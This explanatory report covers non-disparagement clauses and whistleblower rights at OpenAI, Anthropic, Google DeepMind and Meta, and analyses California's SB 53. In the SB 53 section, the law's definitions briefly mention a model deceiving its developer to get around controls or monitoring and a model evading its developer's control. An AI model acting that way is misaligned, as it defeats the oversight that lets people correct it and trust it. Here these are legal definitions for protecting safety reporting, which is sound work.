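In its reply, OpenAI did not commit to any of the principles. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it later said it had introduced in March 2024. An internal hotline covers only part of the second principle, which also requires access to regulators and to an independent organisation.

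No AI developer appears to have adopted all four principles. Few companies published their commitments, which made them difficult to check. OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, and in July 2025 it was still the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

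Two of the signatories soon supported a weaker protection. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California's leaders on 22 August to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. The bill would have protected employees who told the state's attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not anyone who told a newspaper. They praised this limit as part of a careful balance with intellectual property. They may have thought a binding law was worth more than a broader promise that companies could refuse to make. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

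### Which terms the complaint said were illegal

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC in June 2024, arguing that OpenAI's contracts had broken the law. On 1 July, their lawyer, Kohn, sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and published a report about it on 13 July.

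The complaint rested mainly on Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports to it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a statement by the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
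- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the compensation that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The consent requirement is the most obvious obstacle, because an employee who has to ask her company for permission to report it warns the company by asking. The last term removes a financial incentive to report. The SEC can pay people whose information leads to a successful case, and an employee who expects to lose her career may not come forward without the prospect of payment. According to Kohn, the agreements also threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law without recognising their right to report to the government. Whistleblower Network News reported that his firm believed OpenAI might also have breached the Defend Trade Secrets Act and a law against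 obstructing justice.

The rule prohibits companies from impeding reports, and a contract can do this even if it is never enforced, so OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's equity would not have helped much. The changes of May 2024 did not necessarily protect OpenAI either. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording.

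The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a non-disclosure clause. They also wanted OpenAI to have to tell all past and current employees about its violations and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously. They asked for a fine for each improper agreement and an order to undo the "chilling effect" of the old terms. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, added that the SEC should investigate any misconduct the agreements might have stopped employees from disclosing.

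The notice to employees would probably have mattered more than the fines. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 for violating the same rule, and a penalty of that size would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's $80 billion valuation. A notice would have reached people who still believed they could not talk to a regulator. The Right to Warn signatories wanted employees to be free to warn the public, which a notice would not have allowed.

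OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not say whether the earlier contracts had broken the rule, or what had happened to the consent requirement and the waiver of compensation.

### What Congress asked, and what became of the complaint

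On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent Altman twelve questions (U.S. Senate letter, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed these practices itself.

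Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). On tender offers, he only repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. Oddly, he left out OpenAI's June promise to its staff that former employees could take part equally. Repeating it to the senators would have made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw the promise.

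Grassley (2024) wrote the next day to ask for copies of the revised agreements and a list of any SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer to this last question would have shown whether the consent requirement had stopped anyone, although it would not have counted employees who were too afraid to ask.

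OpenAI responded to Grassley through the press. A spokesperson said its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Altman made a similar claim on X. Both statements were too broad, because Kwon had told the other senators a day earlier that mutual agreements were an exception. Grassley's staff had been requesting documents since July, and his spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet provided them.

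OpenAI had said that its employee handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. They also asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. People outside OpenAI could not tell whether the hotline worked without this information.

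The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements by December 2026. Kohn said in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have closed an investigation or never opened one. No regulator has publicly confirmed or rejected the allegation that OpenAI's old contracts violated Rule 21F-17.

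## Did Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others give up their own non-disparagement terms?

Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too. In the summer of 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from theirs, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise. He posted the accusation on an online forum he runs, which is popular with AI safety researchers, and said he was relying on private information he could not share. He knew of no threat to anyone's vested equity, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

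One former Anthropic employee who left in mid-2023 was not under a non-disparagement agreement. Another signed one on leaving in mid-2022, and it forbade them from mentioning it. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic asked only some departing employees to sign. A current employee found no such clause in their contract, but this was weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff did not see its clause until they left.

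### What Anthropic admitted

In July Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had come to think this routine use conflicted with its mission, he wrote, and had been removing the terms from its standard documents since 1 June.

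Anthropic's terms were much easier to refuse because they weren't tied to equity. Suppose an Anthropic engineer earned $400,000 a year and was offered three months' pay to sign a severance agreement. If she refused, she would give up $100,000 that she had not yet earned and keep all her vested equity. An OpenAI engineer with vested units worth $3 million would have believed that she could lose all of them by refusing. But once somebody had signed, the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way at both companies.

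A start-up founder in the discussion defended Anthropic by noting that these clauses are common. The founder had received two severance letter templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The founder argued that dismissals are often messy, and that a company that answers a former employee's public accusations may reveal private facts about other staff or invite a lawsuit. The confidentiality clause exists mainly to hide the size of the payment, so that the next person to leave cannot demand as much.

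The law firm's template shows how a non-disparagement agreement can become secret without anyone planning it. The employee must keep all the terms of the letter confidential. This rule was meant to hide a sum of money, but it also covers the non-disparagement clause.

This makes an innocent origin plausible. The founder also cited an estimate that 70–80% of start-ups use a non-disparagement clause, but it came from Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, and is weaker evidence than a count of real contracts. A clause can do harm even if a company copied it without thinking. Anthropic's staff may learn of dangers that the public has reason to hear about, which seldom happens at an ordinary start-up. McCandlish accepted that the standard terms did not suit the company.

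### Whom Anthropic released

McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka strongly objected that the statement was false, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade mentioning the non-disparagement clause. The former employee from 2022 confirmed that their agreement had been "very explicit" about secrecy, but added that McCandlish might not have known about it.

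Anthropic then wrote that it was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. This was an indirect admission, and Habryka pressed for a plain confirmation. The former employee's account shows that at least one contract clearly included such a term. Other agreements may have been unclear, as McCandlish wrote, but his sentence left out the ones that mattered most.

Anthropic's release had gaps. The company promised not to enforce the agreements against people who wanted to raise concerns about its safety practices, and someone asked whether it would still enforce them against all other criticism. For example, a former employee could rely on the promise if she wanted to say that Anthropic rushed the tests of a new model, but she would have to guess whether Anthropic would count a claim that it misled the public about its lobbying as a safety concern. Critics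 also asked why Anthropic, which now considered the terms wrong for future employees, would not simply release past employees from them.

Anthropic later released the former employee from 2022 completely, not only on matters of safety. It invited others with concerns about their agreements to email its personnel department. A full release may therefore have been available to anyone who asked, but Anthropic did not announce one for everyone.

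Mutual agreements remained in force, as they did at OpenAI. Anthropic wrote that it would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, including those from mutual agreements. Read strictly, this covers only Anthropic's own promises, but the company did not offer to release former employees from theirs. They could still reveal that they had signed, because Anthropic had lifted the secrecy requirement for everyone.

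Anthropic started to remove the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former employees, but told the public only after Habryka's accusation. Some forum members thought it should have said so publicly when the OpenAI story broke. The founder replied that legal changes take time and that far less was at stake than at OpenAI. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, could have told former staff how the terms applied to them before the new contracts were ready. Until July, the unannounced change helped only people who had not yet signed.

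### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

During the dispute over Anthropic, one participant said it would be very strange for a company to put a non-disparagement clause in the papers new employees sign, and that not even OpenAI had done so. Google DeepMind's contracts with staff in Britain had non-disparagement clauses that applied for life.

The clause became public through two people who had resigned over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in May 2023 and worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. She stopped working the day after the agreement was announced, using sick leave and holiday, according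 to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

Liguori had first tried to change the company from inside. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager had refused her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting. She also said Google deleted news articles about Nimbus that she had posted in internal channels if they contained the word "genocide", under a policy against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal. She formally resigned on 20 October.

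The next day she told the BBC that "in principle" she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, posted the clause on X the same day. It was in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, the year OpenAI and Anthropic were dropping their own terms. Kirsch wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He had complained about it to Google in September through a formal protected disclosure, but nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

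The clause gave Google a different kind of power from the one OpenAI had held. Many staff signed it as a condition of employment (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*), so they could not refuse it without refusing the job, and they had already agreed to it by the time they resigned. But nobody has reported that Google tied the clause to equity, and former employees can sell their vested shares without Google's help because its parent company, Alphabet, is listed. Google would therefore probably have had to sue to punish a critic.

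Even a small chance of a lawsuit can frighten someone if the other side is rich enough. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of being sued was different. Alphabet, which is worth about $3.5 trillion, could easily afford years of litigation, while a former employee might have to sell her home to defend herself, even if she won.

Kirsch claimed that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). This is probably true of some staff but not all. Some current staff in Britain found the clause only when Liguori's interview prompted them to check their contracts, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then, though it may now. Outsiders would struggle to find people who knew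 of the clause and stayed silent because of it.

### The staff protest and Google's answer

After the interview, dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly, and others posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November, having reviewed a contract and spoken to two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action from the company. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) presents their request for anonymity as telling in a story about freedom to speak, though employees who talk to reporters often want anonymity even without such a clause.

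On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Four days later, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new hires. NDTV reported that current employees told the Post that Google should remove the clause from existing contracts too.

Neither announcement lets current employees disparage Google, but the terms after employment depend on when they joined. New hires may disparage the company once they leave. Older contracts still contain the lifetime clause, though the executive said Google would not enforce it against former employees. Google does not appear to have announced any amendment to those contracts since.

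Spider's Web noted, in Google's favour, that employees who criticise their company are not automatically impartial. They may misjudge a risk, lack the context for a business decision, or disagree with a choice the company is legally free to make. The site concluded that a sensible rule would neither silence staff completely nor turn every internal dispute into a public leak. But Google does not need a non-disparagement clause to prevent leaks, because confidentiality terms already forbid them. Dropping the clause would expose it to criticism based on public facts, which it can answer publicly.

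### What section 43J voids

British law limits Google's ability to enforce the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section covers former as well as current staff. It applies whether or not the contract mentions it, so the exception that Kirsch found missing exists in law.

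A protected disclosure has to convey information. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the failures listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. A danger can be enough even if nobody has broken a law, which makes the British test wider than California's Section 1102.5.

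If the researcher who finds that a new model could help somebody make a pathogen works in London, no clause in her contract can prevent her from reporting her test results to her managers. The results are information, and they may well tend to show a danger to health. She may still have difficulty if she thinks a disaster is possible but improbable, because the Act refers to a person's health or safety being "likely" to be endangered. Many warnings about advanced AI concern risks of this sort, with a low probability and enormous harm.

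The Act sets stricter conditions for taking the same results to a newspaper. The researcher must reasonably believe the results are substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. Ordinarily, she must also have told her employer or the relevant regulator first, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up if she did. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. If she meets the conditions that apply, section 43J overrides the non-disparagement clause and her NDA.

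Much of what Google's critics want to say falls outside section 43J. When Liguori says it is wrong to sell AI to armed forces, she is giving a moral opinion about publicly known contracts. She considers Google complicit in serious crimes, but a protected disclosure requires information tending to show a legal breach, not just an accusation. Google says it reviews its public-sector contracts against its own policies. A former researcher who writes that Google's published safety tests look careless is also only commenting on public facts. Section 43J probably leaves the clause in force against both.

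Strangely, the law gives the most protection to someone who reveals secret evidence of a danger, but may not protect someone at all if she criticises the company without revealing secrets. Google could still find it hard to win against such a critic, because an English court has to consider freedom of expression before it orders anyone to be silent. But she would have to rely on a judge's view of her case, because no statute plainly voids the clause.

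Section 43J also does little to discourage employers from writing overly broad clauses. It voids the excessive part of a clause but, unlike the SEC's Rule 21F-17, does not penalise the employer for including it. An employee who has never heard of the section may obey an absolute ban. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause may also have come from a template that nobody reconsidered, as Anthropic's defender suggested of severance letters, but it has the same effect on employees who read it.

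### Why a promise is weaker than an amendment

Section 43J does not protect ordinary criticism, so former DeepMind staff depend on Google's promise not to enforce the clause. Spider's Web noted that such a promise is not the same as removing the term from a signed contract. Amending the contract would end the duty, so no later executive could enforce it, but a promise leaves the duty in place.

Suppose a researcher leaves DeepMind in 2027 and publishes a critical essay, relying on the assurance. Two years later, a new head of Google's legal department withdraws the assurance. English courts can stop a company from going back on a promise when someone has relied on it, so her essay would probably be safe. But a company can often restore its rights for the future by giving reasonable notice. If she then published a book, the old non-disparagement clause might apply to it.

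She would also have to prove what Google had promised. The executive gave the assurance internally, to current staff, although it protects former employees, who can no longer read the company's messages. Press reports are some evidence that the promise exists, but they do not reproduce its full terms, so she might not know whether it covers remarks about Google's cloud business as well as its AI, or whether it has exceptions for senior staff.

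In some of its emails to former employees, OpenAI only promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clause. In others, it released the person from the clause, which is stronger and closer to an amendment. Anthropic's general statement was also only a promise not to enforce.

Google could easily remove the uncertainty by changing existing employees' contracts. It would normally need their agreement, but they are unlikely to object to losing a duty of silence. It could also sign a short deed giving up its rights under the clause, which would bind it under English law even if staff gave nothing in return. Google has not said why it has changed only the terms for new hires. It may want to keep the option of enforcing the clause against a senior executive, or its lawyers may not have finished the changes. The promise still has practical value in the meantime, because suing a critic after publicly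 disclaiming the clause would embarrass Google badly. No report suggests that it has sued Liguori or Kirsch.

### Meta and the companies about which little is known

Meta did not give up its non-disparagement clause with Sarah Wynn-Williams and used it against her. She was a director of global public policy at Facebook, as Meta was then called, until the company dismissed her in 2017, and her severance agreement contained the clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's leaders of serious misconduct. Meta called the book false and outdated and took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

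Within days, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its claim that she had broken the agreement. The arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks, but did not decide whether her accusations were true. Her publisher, which had signed nothing with Meta, kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller. In April 2025 she testified about the company before a US Senate subcommittee.

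Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that September that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta said she had not had to pay anything so far. The dispute did not concern AI development, and she was an executive, the kind of employee companies are most likely to pursue. Still, Meta obtained the order more than seven years after she left, over an ordinary type of agreement. This makes it harder to dismiss the DeepMind employees' worry about old contracts as theoretical.

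It is not publicly known whether Meta's AI researchers have signed similar clauses. No contract has become public that shows what Microsoft or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asks of its AI staff. The same is true of newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

The absence of reports is poor evidence that these companies have no such terms. Anthropic had used secret agreements since at least 2022, but the public learned of them only in 2024. Kirsch signed DeepMind's clause in 2024 and published it more than two years later, after resigning. Neither company disclosed anything until insiders or their contacts had spoken. A company could show whether it has such terms by publishing its standard employment and exit documents, which contain few secrets a competitor could use.

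| Developer | Terms found | How they came to light | Who was released | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Secret lifetime clause in exit agreements, with a threat to vested equity | Vox published the terms in May 2024 | Most former employees, by individual emails | Mutual agreements and NDAs |
| Anthropic | Clauses in severance agreements and some non-US employment contracts, at least one of them secret | Forum posts in mid-2024 | All signers may reveal their agreements and raise safety concerns; at least one person received a full release | Mutual agreements; unclear position on criticism unrelated to safety |
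| Google DeepMind | Lifetime clause in the contracts of some British staff | Liguori's interview and Kirsch's post on 21 October 2026 | Nobody by a known amendment; Google promised not to enforce the clause against former staff | The clause in older contracts; a ban during employment for new hires |
| Meta | Clause in Wynn-Williams's severance agreement of 2017; terms for AI staff unknown | Meta's arbitration case in March 2025 | No known release | Unknown for AI staff |
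| xAI | None public | No disclosure found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | None public for AI staff | No disclosure found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab | None public | No disclosure found | Unknown | Unknown |

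## What does California's SB 53 require of frontier developers?

Former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend heavily on assurances that the companies might later withdraw. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some employees of AI developers a legal right to report dangers, and their employers cannot take that right away by contract. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the broader SB 1047.

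SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report problems, under sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### Which companies and employees it covers

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes later refinements such as fine-tuning, so a company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In a guide updated in July 2026, METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and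 xAI among the developers subject to SB 53 and similar laws.

The ban on silencing or punishing employees applies to every frontier developer. Only large ones must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, so a start-up with a very large model but no revenue would not need one.

Most of a developer's staff do not qualify for the new protection. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are:

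- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or tampering with them, that results in death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

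A researcher who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen clearly qualifies, and so does a security engineer who guards the weights. An engineer who spends one month of the year building safety filters and the other eleven building shopping features is a less clear case, because the definition doesn't specify how much of the job must concern these risks. The definition excludes contractors, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

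### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
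- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. For example, it would not cover a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time, because the deaths would not result from a single incident or involve a weapon, crime or escape. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. An engineer who fears that the Pentagon's lawful use of a model will accidentally kill hundreds of people therefore cannot rely on it.

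SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a risk to be foreseeable and material but sets no minimum probability. The law may therefore suit warnings about improbable catastrophes better than the British law that protects DeepMind's London staff. A 2% chance that a model helps somebody kill thousands of people could well be material, though employees can't be sure a judge would agree.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to this vagueness, arguing that the law needs a bright line because researchers often disagree about what is risky. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected from the employees' side that companies would litigate every phrase. A bright line would help both sides, but to draw one, legislators would have had to describe dangers that nobody has seen yet.

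### Which reports it protects, and to whom

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of that risk. It also protects her if she reports that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. Reports of danger are protected even if no law has been broken, which fills the gap that Bullock and Arnold had identified.

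The text of SB 53 supports the view that covered employees can report a danger before it causes harm, as long as the danger is catastrophic. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* claims that employees can mostly report only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to be a misreading. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident do involve harm that has already happened, but the list determines which jobs are covered, not what employees may report. When the newspaper asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, whether employees could report a concern before the harm, he replied, "I think it would be before or after".

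Reports about the transparency rules could prove more useful in practice. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If managers rush the tests, as Jacob Hilton feared at OpenAI, and this breaks a commitment in the framework, the developer has also broken the law. An employee can report that without proving that anyone was in danger. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

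This brings back part of the problem Bullock and Arnold warned about, because a company that promises less in its framework has less to violate. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring every framework to address ten topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of using a model inside the company, but it sets no standard for how well the company must handle them.

SB 53 protects an employee's report if it goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It is probably California's, because SB 53 lets employees use the state Attorney General's hotline, and the federal Attorney General would already count as a federal authority. Luskin also questioned whether a member of Congress is a federal authority,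 which the text leaves unclear.

### What developers have to do

A frontier developer may not make, adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, and may not retaliate against an employee who makes them. It also may not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting ordinary law-breaking under Section 1102.5. That older section referred to employers' rules, regulations and policies but not to contracts. In January 2026, Mondaq published advice that company lawyers review their NDAs for this reason.

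The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace at all times, give new hires an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to remote workers. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

A company that sends individual notices must decide who is covered, and an engineer left off the list may wrongly conclude that she has no rights. Posting a notice on the wall avoids this. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary for employers, states that all employees must receive notice. The statute requires notice only for covered employees, but a company that notifies everyone doesn't have to decide who is covered.

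A large developer must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. To use it, an employee only has to believe in good faith that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so in practice it needs a way to message her without knowing her name.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This exception matters most when the accused is the chief executive. Quarterly sharing can be too slow to let directors act before a release. If a researcher reports a dangerous model the day after the directors receive their quarterly summary, and the company releases the model six weeks later, the directors may not learn of her report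 until six weeks after the release.

SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require an independent investigator. Reports made through the channel it requires go only to the company's own leaders, unlike in the Right to Warn signatories' proposal, so an employee who wants to inform a regulator must do so separately.

### How an employee can enforce her rights

Suppose the pathogen researcher writes to the Attorney General in March and her employer dismisses her in April, citing budget cuts. If she sues, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. An email from her manager complaining about the report might be enough.

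The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A list of planned redundancies from February naming her would help, but her manager's recollection that her work had been disappointing probably would not, unless someone had recorded those concerns at the time.

A covered employee who sues can get a temporary court order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

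SB 53 is much less clear about what money the employee herself can recover. Luskin noted that it does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which are typical in whistleblower laws. She also noted that it permits arbitration agreements, so a company might be able to move the dispute out of open court. The employee can combine her claim with other claims under state law, which may fill some of the gaps.

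SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large developers that break the transparency rules, for example by failing to report an incident or follow their own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and it does not cover retaliation. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) noted that the bill did not clearly specify who would enforce the whistleblower provisions. The office expected costs for the Labor Commissioner, who handles many employment complaints. In practice, however, a dismissed researcher may have to bring the case herself.

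The protection does not clearly extend to equity either. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 53 does not mention clawbacks, which OpenAI had threatened. But the statute does not limit retaliation to dismissal, so a company that cancelled a researcher's vested equity because she wrote to the Attorney General would very likely be retaliating. The newspaper also read a clause on lost share value as limiting what whistleblowers could recover, but the clause only means that a fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe.

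### Four cases

Before 2026, the law did not protect the San Francisco researcher in the earlier example. Under SB 53, she is now a covered employee because she tests models for catastrophic risks. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the model could help somebody kill more than 50 people with a pathogen, she can send her results to the Attorney General despite her NDA. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

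Section 1102.5 has an exemption for employers' trade-secret rules, but the new section does not, so the company would find it hard to object that her results were a trade secret. If the release also broke the company's published framework, she could claim under both sections and seek Section 1102.5's penalty of up to $10,000.

Suppose a product manager at the same company reads the test results in a launch document and writes the same letter. SB 53 does not protect her warning about the danger, because managing catastrophic risk is not part of her job. But if the document shows that the company skipped a test its framework requires, she can report that as a breach of law, and Section 1102.5 protects any employee who does so. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees. METR and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* both give this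 interpretation.

The product manager would therefore be wise to write about the broken promise as well as the pathogen. If the company broke no promise and made no false statement, she would have to rely on the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, which Kohn recommended to AI employees in 2024. Luskin considers this rule broader and easier to use than SB 53. The new statute might strengthen her claim under that rule, because California has now declared a public interest in catastrophic AI risks. But the company could reply that legislators deliberately excluded product managers. A colleague in New York would not need a safety job to be protected when reporting the danger, because New York law already protects employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

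If the safety researcher gives her results to a journalist, neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 protects her, because neither law lists journalists as recipients of protected disclosures. Her company can dismiss her and sue her for breaching the NDA. Writing to the Attorney General first would not help much. If the company dismissed her soon after she did both, she might show that the letter contributed to her dismissal, but the company could answer that it would have dismissed anyone who gave test results to a newspaper, and a court might well agree.

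California thus rejected the Right to Warn signatories' request to protect people who go public after other routes fail. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may protect disclosures to the press, according to METR, because it bars retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations without naming permitted recipients.

In the last case, a safety researcher left in 2024, signed a non-disparagement clause, and now wants to publish an essay calling her old company reckless. SB 53 does not protect her. It covers reports to authorities and within the company, so a developer can still ask departing staff never to criticise it in public. Older California law limits such clauses, but those limits do not cover warnings about dangerous models.

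SB 53 may not protect a former employee who writes to the Attorney General. It defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for" certain risks and, unlike the British Employment Rights Act, does not mention former staff. The company could argue that she lost her protection when she left.

A court has good reasons to reject that argument. Exit agreements mainly restrict people after they leave, so a ban on contracts that silence employees would achieve little if it ended on their last day. SB 53 also prohibits enforcing such contracts, not just entering into them, and states that courts should interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. If the law covers former staff, it would protect them when they write to the Attorney General, even those with mutual agreements, whom OpenAI and Anthropic never released. People who leave now have a stronger case, because they are normally still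 employees when the company asks them to sign.

### How the protections changed during drafting

Early versions of the bill covered far more people than the final law. The March 2025 text protected every employee of a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). By July the bill also covered contractors. The bill's sponsors argued that broad NDAs and non-disparagement agreements could keep staff from reporting safety concerns, even to the government.

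On 5 September, amendments removed contractors from the new protection, limited it to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, and added the exception for federal activity. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

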